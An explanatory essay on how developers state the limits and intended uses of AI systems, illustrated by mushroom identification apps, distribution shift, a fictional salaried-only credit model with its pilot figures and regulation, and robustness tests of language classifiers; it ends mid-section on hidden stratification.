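# Stating where an AI system should not be used: limitations, edge cases and the boundaries of intended use

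## What a boundary of use is, and why performance falls outside it

A boundary of use separates the cases for which a developer built and tested an AI system from the cases for which it did not. The developer may state it in a manual, a product label, a contract or a model card (a short structured document that accompanies a model). It can cover whom or what the system may assess, which inputs it accepts, where it may operate and which decisions people may base on its output. Ordinary products have boundaries too, such as a ladder's maximum load. Boundaries are harder to set for AI systems because most such systems are fitted to examples rather than built from written rules, and a model's accuracy on a new case depends on how closely that case resembles the examples. An overloaded ladder at least bends, but a model's answer on an unfamiliar case usually looks like any other answer.

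### The main terms in one example

A system's intended use is the purpose, users, population and setting for which its developer built and tested it. The intended use of the app *Mushroom Identifier*, for example, is to suggest a mushroom's name from a photograph. Its App Store listing describes a model that covers 84 mushrooms and returns the three names that best match the photograph, with a confidence level.

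A limitation is a known condition under which the system still runs but performs worse. For mushroom identification apps, limitations include poor light, undergrowth that hides part of the specimen, and mushrooms still at the button stage. Accuracy collapses in these conditions, according to *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, a news report on a test of 12 identification tools published in *npj Science of Food*.

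An out-of-scope use is one for which the developer says the system is unsuitable or untested. The developer of Mushroom Identifier, for example, says, "This app is NOT meant to tell you which mushrooms are edible". An edge case is a rare or extreme input or situation, at or near the limit of what the developer built the system to handle, such as a mushroom that a parasitic mould has overgrown and discoloured. Photographing such a mushroom is not misuse. Foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that the developer could expect from ordinary human behaviour, such as a forager using the app to decide whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

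Out-of-scope use and foreseeable misuse overlap but are not the same. A court that relied on a mushroom identification app to settle which species had poisoned someone would be using it well outside its scope, in a way few developers would foresee. Eating a mushroom because an app identified it as edible from a photograph is both out of scope and foreseeable. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023), an Australian study, reports a rise in poisonings after apps misidentified poisonous species as edible. The Hangzhou rumour-checking account 杭州辟谣 (2026), in *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？*, described a man in Zhejiang province who used an AI tool to check whether his wild mushrooms were poisonous. It classed them as non-toxic, and the man cooked them and ended up in intensive care with acute kidney failure. Yang (2026), in *Why AI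 might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, reports that poison specialists in France suspect AI identification caused a jump in cases in autumn 2026, though this is unconfirmed.

The developer chooses where the boundary runs. Another developer advertises a similar app, *Mushroom Identifier & Forage*, on the App Store with the words "Instantly identify if it's safe to eat with AI", and adds further down the listing that nobody should treat the results as medical or dietary advice. For ordinary products, the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC understand intended use as use that follows the manufacturer's information (the EU's AI Act has its own legal definitions). On that understanding, the second developer has arguably put eating the mushrooms inside the boundary, and the definition doesn't require the app to be accurate enough for that use.

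Only tests can settle that. The Australian study tested three apps on photographs of 78 specimens from 2020 and 2021. The best app named 49% correctly, but the margins of error were too wide to rank the three reliably. In the *npj Science of Food* test, which used more than 100 photographs of close to 60 species, the best tool failed almost one time in seven, which may be acceptable for a nature diary but is far too often for deciding what to eat.

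### Four kinds of boundary

Boundaries differ in what they restrict. A population boundary limits which people or things the system may assess. An input boundary limits the form and quality of the data, and a setting boundary limits the place, equipment and working routine. A decision boundary limits what people may do with the output.

For a classifier of skin lesion images, the population boundary might exclude children, or diseases absent from the training images. The input boundary might exclude phone snapshots and allow only pictures from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that doctors hold against the skin. The intended setting might be a specialist clinic, where every patient has been referred by a worried doctor, rather than a pharmacy that offers checks to anyone. The output might be suitable for helping a dermatologist choose which lesions to biopsy, but not for deciding to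 send a patient home untested.

Medical device regulators ask for much of this on the label. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of such regulators, lists the intended use and user, input requirements, the populations and conditions the device is suitable for, its known limitations, and the conditions under which the manufacturer tested it.

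Some of the four kinds of boundary are easier to enforce than others. Software can reject a blurred image or refuse a patient whose recorded age is under 18. It is harder for software to detect the setting in which it is being used. Software can do almost nothing to enforce a decision boundary, because an app shows the same mushroom name whether the user copies it into a notebook or cooks the mushroom, and the user, photograph and forest may be the same too. The medical review *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* draws this kind of boundary. It accepts recognition apps as auxiliary or educational tools but not for judging edibility or ruling out poisoning, and it cites a similar warning from the French health agency ANSES.

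### Why a learned model gives no warning

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that its outputs match the right answers on the training examples as closely as possible. This does little to determine the output for cases far from those examples. A simple equation has the same weakness. As *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) points out, it may fit the available data and still fail outside the physical conditions it was intended for.

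A classifier's scores can also mislead outside the boundary, because in the usual design they must add up to 1 across all the answers the model can give. If a model that can name 84 species is given a photograph of an 85th, it still divides the full 1 among the 84. If the new species looks much more like one of them than the rest, that name may receive 0.9 while the other 83 share the remaining 0.1. The 0.9 only compares that name with the others on the list, so it is weak evidence that the right name is on the list at all.

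Qian Yaguan, who heads an AI faculty at a university in Zhejiang, gave 杭州辟谣 a similar explanation, saying that image recognition relies on statistical regularities among pixels and involves no concept of a mushroom or a toxin. A little shade or soil can disrupt the match. The display often makes the problem worse by hiding the uncertainty. Mushroom apps compute a ranked list of probabilities, but according to *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* they show only a single name.

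*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* summarises an analysis of a 2019 international skin-image challenge. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each diagnosis) fell from 82.0% on familiar kinds of images to 58.8% on a dataset closer to the variety of real clinics. Diagnoses absent from the training data were particularly hard. The review warns that a system that cannot detect when an input is unfamiliar may give a confident answer where deferring to a doctor would be safer.

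Some developers therefore build in abstention, where the system returns no answer on cases it cannot handle. The plant app Flora Incognita gives no name when its best score is below 0.2, and more than one when the score is between 0.2 and 0.7, according to *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*. Such a threshold helps when unfamiliar inputs produce low scores, but it would not catch the 85th mushroom, with its score of 0.9. The developer of Mushroom Identifier concedes that the app's confidence levels can be too high.

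### Three forms of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use. It takes three basic forms, which are easier to distinguish with some notation. Let *x* stand for the inputs, such as a patient's symptoms, and *y* for the outcome, such as a disease. Then P(*x*) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(*y*) is how common the outcome is, and P(*y*|*x*) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs.

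Covariate shift is a change in who or what the system assesses: P(*x*) changes while P(*y*|*x*) stays the same. For example, a hospital that used to treat mostly people under 60 might open a ward for the very old. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives a subtler case, where a hospital updates its screening routine and this changes the laboratory values that a model relies on heavily. The model's performance can fall even if the relation between symptoms and disease is stable, because the model learned that relation well only where it had many examples.

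Prior probability shift, or prevalence shift, is a change in how common the outcome is. P(*y*) changes, while P(*x*|*y*), how a disease appears in patients who have it, does not. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, when the same symptoms make the disease more likely than before. Suppose a system flags 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, both in a specialist clinic and in a general practice. If 20% of the clinic's patients have the disease, 1,000 patients yield 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so 69% of alarms are right. If 2% of the general practice's patients have it, 1,000 patients yield 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about 16% are right, even though the system distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones equally well in both settings.

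In concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, so the same inputs no longer carry the same meaning. The survey of medical imaging gives the example of certain hazy patches on chest X-rays, which doctors would earlier have labelled bacterial pneumonia but which after 2020 might instead mean COVID-19. A change of definition can also cause concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes a case in which an authority raises the threshold above which a measurement counts as positive, so some measurements that used to be positive become negative.

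Each kind of shift has a different remedy. According to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, developers can correct for a new prevalence fairly easily, at least in simple linear models, if they know what it is. For covariate shift, they need examples from the new group. After a concept shift, the old examples are partly wrong, so developers need new ones with up-to-date labels.

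In practice, the forms of shift seldom occur alone. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that the causes of shift occur together more often than not, and notes that different criteria for including patients can produce all three forms at once. Even textbook examples tend to be mixed. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift that slowly degrades a model based on income. But if a given wage no longer indicates the same ability to repay, the relation between income and repayment has changed too.

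According to IMDRF, a device can become less accurate even when its model has not changed, because the patients or the clinical practice around it have. A boundary of use therefore applies to a particular period, whether or not the developer states one.

### What an average hides

A developer can miss a weak spot even without any shift, simply by reporting one figure. Suppose that 95% of cases belong to a group on which a system is 96% accurate, and 5% to a group on which it is 60% accurate. The overall accuracy is

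0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 60% = 91.2% + 3.0% = 94.2%.

The system's overall accuracy is less than two percentage points below its accuracy for the majority group. Yet in 10,000 cases, it makes 380 errors on the 9,500 people in the majority and 200 errors on the 500 in the minority, so about a third of the errors affect 5% of the people.

The usual check is to measure performance on slices, subsets of cases such as one age group or one type of camera. IMDRF recommends tracking performance for clinically relevant subgroups as well as in aggregate. But slices are small, so their results are imprecise. A test of 1,000 cases would contain about 50 from the weak group, and a measured accuracy of 60% on 50 cases is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 46% to 74%. This is a good reason to follow the advice in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* to choose the subgroups before the test and report each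 result with its uncertainty. Performance on a slice also can't be measured if the data don't record which cases belong to it.

Overall accuracy also falls when a group on which the system is less accurate makes up a larger share of the cases. If a new customer buys the same system and 40% of that customer's cases come from the small group, overall accuracy drops to 81.6%. The developer's 94.2% was correct for the developer's own mix of cases. To foresee the drop, the customer would need to know the system's accuracy on each group and each group's share of its own cases.

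### Who needs the statement, and what makes it usable

The developer, the organisation that builds the system, normally writes the statement because it has the training data and test results. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, knows which people the system will be used on and in what conditions. It needs to know the limits before it buys, in enough detail to compare them with its own circumstances. The daily user needs much less text but has to read it at a more awkward moment. IMDRF therefore stresses when and where the information appears, and suggests putting some of it in the device's interface, since a clinician in an emergency has no time to interpret complex outputs without explanation. The person affected, such as a patient or loan applicant, often never sees the document but may have the most use for it, because someone who knows that a system was never tested on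 people like them has grounds to ask for another assessment.

For any of these readers, a usable statement contains a condition they can check, the evidence behind it, and an instruction on what to do instead. *AI to Learn 2.0* asks for similar information: the purpose, the main assumptions, the intended users, and the major exclusions with the chief reason for them. It also asks for a separate rule on when to hand a case to a human reviewer. Knowing why an exclusion exists lets readers judge situations the author did not list.

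Much of the Mushroom Identifier listing is candid but fails by this measure. "Do not rely on the results from this app" covers every use, including the intended one, so it cannot guide anyone who has decided to use the app. The limit of 84 mushrooms is real, but a user holding an unknown mushroom cannot tell whether it is one of the 84. A developer could write a more useful statement for Picture Mushroom, the most accurate app in the Australian study: "Do not use this app to decide whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat. In a test on specimens sent to a poisons centre and a botanic garden, it correctly named only 60% of death caps. Buy mushrooms from a shop, and if you have already eaten a wild one, call the poisons centre without waiting for symptoms." Users can easily check whether this warning applies, because they know whether they are about to eat something.

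Stating that a use is inappropriate may not prevent it, and assessors have begun to check for further safeguards. The grading scheme in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) covers whether a team has identified inappropriate uses and whether it has taken contractual and technical steps to prevent them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

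A limit can also appear in a system's documentation but be missing from the instructions the system loads. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of instruction files that AI research agents load before carrying out a task. The library's general description places whole areas, such as diagnosis of individual patients, outside its scope, but only 10 of the 163 instruction files contain an explicit limit of their own.

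## A credit model restricted to salaried applicants

Lenders use underwriting models to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, as FinRegLab, a US research organisation, explains in a guide to AI in finance. These models make a good first case because borrowers either repay or default, so the lender eventually learns how accurate its predictions were and can calculate how much the mistakes cost. The bank in the example below, its model, its pilot and all its figures are fictional.

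### From 50,000 loans to a prediction

A US bank wants to predict which applicants for an unsecured personal loan will default within a year. It has records of 50,000 past loans, all of them to full-time salaried employees, because its application form has always required payslips. The bank's developers fit a model to these records. The two inputs that matter most are the monthly income on the payslip and the number of months the applicant has worked for the current employer. In the records, people with higher incomes and more time with their employer defaulted less often.

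The developers then test the model on salaried loans from a later year, and it works for these borrowers. On average it predicts a 4.0% chance of default, and 4.1% of them default.

The following year the bank wants more customers and proposes to drop the payslip requirement so that self-employed people can apply. The new form still has boxes for monthly income and months with the current employer, and the model is the same.

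### What the two inputs mean for a freelancer

An employee's latest payslip is a good guide to the next one. A freelance designer might invoice $9,000 in March, nothing in April and $6,000 in May, and spend $1,500 a month on software and subcontractors. The designer's "monthly income" could be $9,000 (the best month), $6,000 (the latest), $5,000 (the average) or $3,500 (the average after costs). An applicant could enter any of these in good faith, and the model would return a different risk for each.

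The employment box causes a bigger problem because the designer has no employer. Entering zero makes the designer look like someone who has just started a job. If the designer leaves the box blank, the software may fill in the average from the old records, making it look as if the designer has had a steady job for several years. Some applicants will enter the age of their business, and others the time they have worked for their largest client.

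Even a freelancer's careful answer means something different from the same answer in the training data. Five years with one employer suggest that the employer wants to keep the person, who may also get notice or severance pay if the job ends. Five years of freelancing show that a business has survived so far, but its main client could leave next week. An employee and a freelancer can therefore have identical entries, say $5,000 and 60 months, and different chances of default. This is concept shift, so another 500,000 salaried loans would not help, because they would only make the bank's estimate of how salaried people behave more precise.

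The software raises no error at any point, because $5,000 and 60 months are ordinary values.

### What the pilot found

The bank's risk team asks for a pilot before the full launch. The bank approves self-employed applicants whose predicted risk falls below its usual cut-off, lends $10,000 to each until it has made 1,200 loans, and waits a year. The average predicted default rate is 4.0%, the same as for salaried borrowers, which would mean 48 defaults, but 90 borrowers (7.5%) default.

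To see whether bad luck could explain the gap, the team calculates the standard error of the observed rate:

√(0.075 × 0.925 / 1,200) ≈ 0.0076, or 0.76 percentage points.

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side, from 6.0% to 9.0%. The predicted 4.0% is far outside it. (A smaller gap would have needed a larger pilot to detect.)

The bank loses half of each defaulted loan on average. Its margin, which is what it earns after funding and running costs but before defaults, is 3% of the amount lent. So its profit, as a share of the amount lent, is

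3% − (default rate × 50%).

| Borrowers | Default rate | Expected loss | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, observed | 4.1% | 2.05% | +0.95% |
| Self-employed, predicted | 4.0% | 2.0% | +1.0% |
| Self-employed, observed | 7.5% | 3.75% | −0.75% |

The bank expected to earn $120,000 on the $12 million it lent in the pilot, but it lost $90,000. It breaks even at a default rate of 6.0%, which is the bottom of the interval, so even on a favourable reading of the pilot it would earn almost nothing on these loans.

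The bank could easily have missed this without a separate count. If it had launched the new form straight away and self-employed people had taken 8% of new loans, the default rate across all borrowers would have been about 4.4%, which looks like a slightly bad year.

### The statement the bank should write

The bank now has enough evidence to state where the model works, where it fails and where nobody knows. A full statement might read:

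> The personal loan model estimates the chance that a borrower will default within 12 months on an unsecured loan of up to $20,000. The bank built it on 50,000 loans to full-time employees. Staff should use the score, under the normal lending rules, for full-time employees who have recent payslips from a company they do not own. In a test on later loans to such borrowers, the model predicted 4.0% defaults and 4.1% occurred. Staff should not use the score for people who earn their main income from self-employment. In a pilot of 1,200 loans to this group, the model predicted 4.0% defaults and 7.5% occurred (95% interval 6.0% to 9.0%). The model needs a payslip income and a length of service, which these applicants do not have, and staff should not enter substitute figures. These applications should go to the self-employed lending desk, which will assess two years of tax returns and 12 months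 of bank statements and reply within five working days. The model is untested for part-time and seasonal employees, pensioners, people who combine a salary with freelance work, and owners who draw a salary from their own company, because the bank has too few past loans to these groups. Staff should not use the score to approve or refuse these applicants. An underwriter will assess each applicant's own income, and will count part-time and pension income in full unless that applicant's circumstances give a reason not to. Staff who are unsure which group applies should treat the applicant as untested. The credit risk team will review this statement by 31 December 2027, or sooner if defaults among covered borrowers exceed 5%.

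The statement separates excluded applicants from untested ones because the bank has different evidence about each group. It has evidence that the score is misleading for self-employed people, and testing the same model again would be pointless until it has better inputs. The bank has no evidence either way about part-time employees, but they do have payslips and an employer, so a test might well justify covering them.

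Company owners need a separate mention because they can issue themselves payslips. These will pass any check that requires only a payslip, even though an owner's income depends on the business much as a freelancer's does.

A hurried developer might instead write: "This model was developed primarily using data from salaried borrowers. Performance may vary for other customer segments. Users should exercise appropriate judgement." This is all true, but it doesn't tell a loan officer with a freelancer's application and a predicted risk of 4.0% whether the real risk is likely to be higher or lower, by how much, or what to do with the application. The officer will probably use the score, since nothing else is available, and the bank can later point out that it gave a warning.

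Even the good version works only if people read it, so the bank should also build the boundary into its software. The form can ask for the applicant's main source of income first, and the system can withhold the score unless the answer is full-time employment. This is abstention by a fixed rule, and it fails when the answer is wrong. A freelancer with one large client may honestly tick "employee", and an officer with a sales target may suggest that answer. The bank can catch some of these cases by checking bank statements, because wages usually arrive from one payer on a regular date.

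### Why the bank knew so little about these applicants

A bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. If *D* stands for default and *x* for what the bank knows about an applicant, then

P(*D*|*x*) = P(*D*|*x*, approved) × P(approved|*x*) + P(*D*|*x*, refused) × P(refused|*x*).

The bank's records contain everything on the right-hand side except P(*D*|*x*, refused), the default rate that refused applicants would have had.

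This gap can do more harm when the records include a few people from the group. Suppose 1,000 freelancers had applied and branch managers had approved 200, mostly people whose businesses they knew. Six of the 200 defaulted, or 3%. The default rate for all 1,000 could be anything from 0.6%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 80.6%, if none would have. If 10% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the overall rate is 8.6%. A model trained on the 200 loans would learn the 3% rate, and the developers could truthfully report that their data included self-employed borrowers.

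Credit modellers call the attempt to fill this gap "reject inference". One method uses the existing model to guess how refused applicants would have behaved, which assumes that the model is right about those applicants. Another uses their repayment records with other lenders, but these exist only for people whom another lender accepted. Lending to a small random sample of applicants whom the bank would normally refuse is the most reliable method, but also the most expensive.

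The pilot has the same gap in its data, on a smaller scale. The bank approved self-employed applicants only if they fell below its usual cut-off, so the 7.5% figure doesn't cover those above it, some of whom may have been safe to lend to.

Lenders are also much more likely to notice when a model underestimates a group's risk than when it overestimates it. Underestimating the risk leads to bad loans, which appear as losses in the bank's accounts. When the model overestimates the risk, the bank refuses people who would have repaid, and no loss is recorded. A bank that writes its exclusions only after losing money will therefore tend to miss the groups whose risk its model overestimates.

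In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that widely used US credit scores predict default less precisely for historically underserved groups. They traced this mainly to the information in people's credit files, some of which record few past debts, and much less to how the models were fitted. They estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approvals for disadvantaged groups.

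The bank's model in the pilot was wrong on average about self-employed borrowers, but a noisy score can be right on average for a group and still confuse its safer members with its riskier ones. The lender then refuses people who would have repaid and accepts others who will not. Comparing the group's predicted and observed default rates, as the pilot did, would not reveal this, so the lender also has to check whether borrowers with better scores default less. Missing outcomes also make thin files harder to fix, because a person whom lenders refuse gets no chance to build the record that would make the next score more accurate.

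### Does the restriction shut people out?

The obvious objection to a "salaried only" rule is that most of the people it excludes would have repaid. In the pilot, 1,110 of the 1,200 self-employed borrowers did. Refusing all of them would have avoided 90 defaults, but the bank would have turned away more than twelve borrowers who repaid for each one who defaulted. The rule also stops the bank from collecting the data that could justify lifting it.

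This is a strong argument against refusing self-employed people, but a weaker one for scoring them with the existing model. Of the people that model approved, 90 defaulted, 42 more than predicted, and a default can damage someone's credit record for years. The bank would also have to recover its losses, perhaps by charging other borrowers more. Excluded applicants need an assessment that works for them, and the bank has several ways to provide one.

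Manual review is the quickest to set up. An underwriter can see from bank statements that a freelancer has eight regular clients and six months of savings, neither of which the model takes into account. But review is expensive compared with the profit on a small loan. At a 4% default risk, the bank makes $100 on a $10,000 loan, while a two-hour review at $60 an hour costs $120. The bank also pays for reviews that end in refusal. Manual review makes sense mainly for larger loans, or where the underwriter can pick out applicants who are safer than average. Underwriters also make mistakes, so the bank should track the outcomes of their decisions as it does for the model.

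A separate model would be cheaper per application, and the bank can use the pilot data to estimate how much work it would take. Suppose half of the 1,200 borrowers had a predicted risk of 2% and the other half 6%. If 22 of the 600 lower-risk borrowers and 68 of the 600 higher-risk borrowers defaulted, the old model still ranks self-employed people usefully, but its predictions are too low. The bank could roughly double the predictions and lend to the safer half, whose actual default rate of 3.7% leaves a profit of about 1.2%. If the figures were 42 and 48, the model would barely distinguish safe from risky borrowers, and the bank would lose money even on the half that looked safer. The bank would then need new inputs, such as average income over 12 months, income in the weakest quarter and the share of income from the largest client. Both patterns total 90 defaults, so the bank needs the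 default rate for each half, as well as the overall rate of 7.5%, to distinguish them.

The bank could also charge self-employed borrowers more. It would earn its expected 1% again with a margof 4.75% if defaults stayed at 7.5%. But defaults might rise, because higher repayments are harder to meet and the borrowers most willing to accept them may be those whom other lenders have refused. The 1,110 borrowers who repay would also be covering the losses from the 90 who default.

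To build a good separate model, the bank needs more loan outcomes, which probably requires a second pilot. It can limit the harm by capping the size of each loan, stopping early if defaults run well above the forecast, and agreeing in advance how to treat borrowers who fall behind. The first pilot cost the bank $90,000, which is modest for evidence that could open a new market, but it also harmed the borrowers who defaulted.

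I would accept the restriction on these terms, provided non-salaried applicants have a real alternative. A lending desk that takes six weeks to reply, or approves almost nobody, is in practice refusing them. The bank should therefore publish, at least internally, how many non-salaried people apply, how many it approves and how long they wait.

### What US law says about a "salaried only" rule

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, prohibit lenders from discriminating on grounds including race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. An April 2026 rule in the Federal Register also lists income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. Self-employment is not among these grounds, so a lender may generally treat freelancers and employees differently.

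Part-time workers and pensioners have more protection. Under the regulation, as quoted in a post in BankersOnline's *re underwriting income stream*, a lender may not discount or exclude income because it comes from part-time employment or is a pension, though it may consider the amount and whether the income will probably continue. The current version of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, in effect since 21 July 2026, explains that a lender must judge the reliability of such income from the applicant's actual circumstances, not from statistics about a group. The lender also may not penalize applicants because their only earnings come from a part-time job.

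A rule that refused everyone without a full-time salary would therefore be risky for a US lender, because it would automatically disregard part-time wages and pensions. Even if the bank ran a pilot with pensioners and 7.5% of them defaulted, it could not use that group figure to discount the next applicant's pension. So the bank's statement tells underwriters to count part-time wages and pensions in full unless the individual case gives a reason not to. Sending part-time employees to a slower or stricter review might also count as treating their income negatively, so the bank has a reason to test the model on these applicants soon.

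The commentary leaves room for automated scoring. A lender may ignore income, or add up all the income an applicant states without checking its reliability. If it checks only some components of income, it must treat unchecked protected income as reliable.

Suppose the first screen of the bank's website asks visitors how they earn their living and tells freelancers that they don't qualify. The bank must still follow the rules on notifying applicants because, according to the CFPB, a lender that evaluates information about a consumer, decides to decline and says so has treated the inquiry as an application.

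A "salaried only" rule could also unintentionally exclude more people from one ethnic group than another. Regulation B used to contain an "effects test" for such cases. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* page, the bureau removed the test in a final rule of 22 April 2026 and declared that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. Neutral criteria now break this law only if they work as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A bank that wants to know whether its rule excludes some groups more than others will have to choose to measure this itself.

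Under Regulation Z, mortgage lenders must also make a reasonable, good-faith determination that the borrower can repay, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). If they rely on current income, they must consider the borrower's employment status, which according to the notice may be part-time, seasonal or irregular. Lenders therefore have little excuse for using a form that only makes sense for people with a permanent job, though the rule doesn't oblige them to lend to anyone.

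### What bank supervisors ask for

US supervisors have long treated misuse of a sound model as a risk in itself. Their main guidance was SR 11-7, issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC also had a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC rescinded its 1997 bulletin the same day in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

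In SR 26-2, the agencies warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk. They advise a bank that plans to extend a model to a new use to first consider further analysis of that use and its limitations, and to review whether its existing controls are adequate. The pilot provided such an analysis. The agencies also recommend starting development with a clear statement of purpose, comparing predictions with real outcomes, and watching for changes in a bank's clients.

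But the guidance is not binding. The agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank that scored freelancers with a model meant for salaried applicants would hear from its supervisor only if the consequences were serious enough, or if it had unusually large exposure to model risk.

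Many lenders buy their models, so the people who know what was in the training data work for another company. SR 26-2 acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still advises banks to understand the development data and check the model's performance. For a model that predicts default, a buyer could start by asking how many of the training loans went to self-employed people and how those loans turned out. Documentation should make these questions easy to answer. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) reports that banks design machine-learning models in different ways but commonly keep careful records of their analyses and design choices.

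The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), a draft for consultation, proposes more detailed rules. Under the draft, lenders should define a model's scope of application before they start building it, record its intended use in an inventory, and not use any model missing from that inventory. They should also validate the models they buy, even if the vendor provides certificates, and consider limiting the use of an AI model if the vendor discloses too little about it. Neither this draft nor SR 26-2 uses a salaried-only model as an example, and the CFPB's comments on part-time income are closer to that case.

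The two documents also differ on what counts as a model. SR 26-2 excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. It covers the bank's default model but probably not the software rule that withholds a score from freelancers, even though that rule decides who gets an automated answer. The Indian draft includes decision rules that materially affect business decisions, so a lender there would have to document and validate the rule too.

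Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) describes the draft that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published in November 2025. In March 2026 MAS announced a toolkit with a practical handbook, developed by a consortium of financial institutions and other industry partners, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies and take effect a year later, and that firms should manage risks proportionately across a system's life cycle, including those from third-party AI.

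The Singapore guidelines cover all AI technologies, which matters for the bank's self-employed lending desk. Reading 12 months of bank statements is slow, and the bank may be tempted to have a generative AI system summarise them for the underwriter. That system would need its own boundary, such as which languages and account types the bank had tested it on. SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing and leaves banks to choose suitable controls, though the OCC says the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of both. The Singapore guidelines would cover the summaries, and Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

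## Tests that search for edge cases

The bank knew which group to pilot because it was about to open its loans to self-employed people. Developers often know only a model's average accuracy, not which cases account for its errors. They can write tests for weaknesses they already suspect, or search the model's errors for unexpected patterns. Either way, they are looking for a named condition with a measured failure rate, which they can include in the documentation.

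### Writing tests for suspected weaknesses

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted software testing to models that process language. Their method, CheckList, starts with a table in which the rows are abilities, such as coping with negation, typos or names, and the columns are three types of test. They tried it on commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive, negative or neutral.

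A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. To test negation, the researchers wrote the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and had software fill in every combination from word lists, producing sentences like "I didn't love the food". All of these sentences are negative, and Google's service got 76.4% of them wrong.

An invariance test changes a detail of the input that should not affect the output. The researchers took real tweets to airlines and swapped one place name for another, such as Cuba for Canada. They counted a failure if the classification changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

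In a directional test, a change to the input should either move the output in a known direction or leave it unchanged. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet, for example, should not raise its sentiment score. A rise of more than 0.1 counted as a failure. Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs, so nobody has to label the tweets first.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
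| "The food is not poor" (not negative) | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" (not negative) | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Swap a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

These failure rates date from November 2019, and the services may have changed since. The gap between results on such tests and ordinary accuracy figures is of more lasting interest. BERT, a research model, was 91.5% accurate on the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but it misclassified 84.8% of the template sentences with the negation at the end.

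The Microsoft team had already tested its service on public benchmarks and on its own sets of negations and emojis, and had fixed faults that customers reported. Ribeiro and colleagues invited the team to a five-hour session, where it devised about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many faults it hadn't known about. Some of the team's test ideas were new to the researchers, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and complaints that depend on an expectation ("There was no AC").

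In a small experiment, eighteen people with some experience of language models had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided and found an average of 2.2 significant bugs each. Another six received only a short list of abilities to consider and found 5.5. The last six had both the list and the template software and found 6.2. These results suggest that most of the gain came from the list, which is easy to provide.

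Later researchers have automated the invariance idea. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes 36 rules, each pairing a change to the input with its expected effect on the output. In about 550,000 tests, the models broke the expected relation 18% of the time on average. GPT-4 did best, at 14%. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) present a tool that runs such tests and can take new rules, tasks and models. They tried it on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all well behind current models. A broken relation needs checking, because a supposedly harmless change may have altered the input's meaning.

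### Weak slices that nobody labelled

All these tests begin with someone suspecting a weakness. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studies weak slices that the labels in the data do not mark. Its clearest example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The paper measures the model's performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition higher than a randomly chosen one without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

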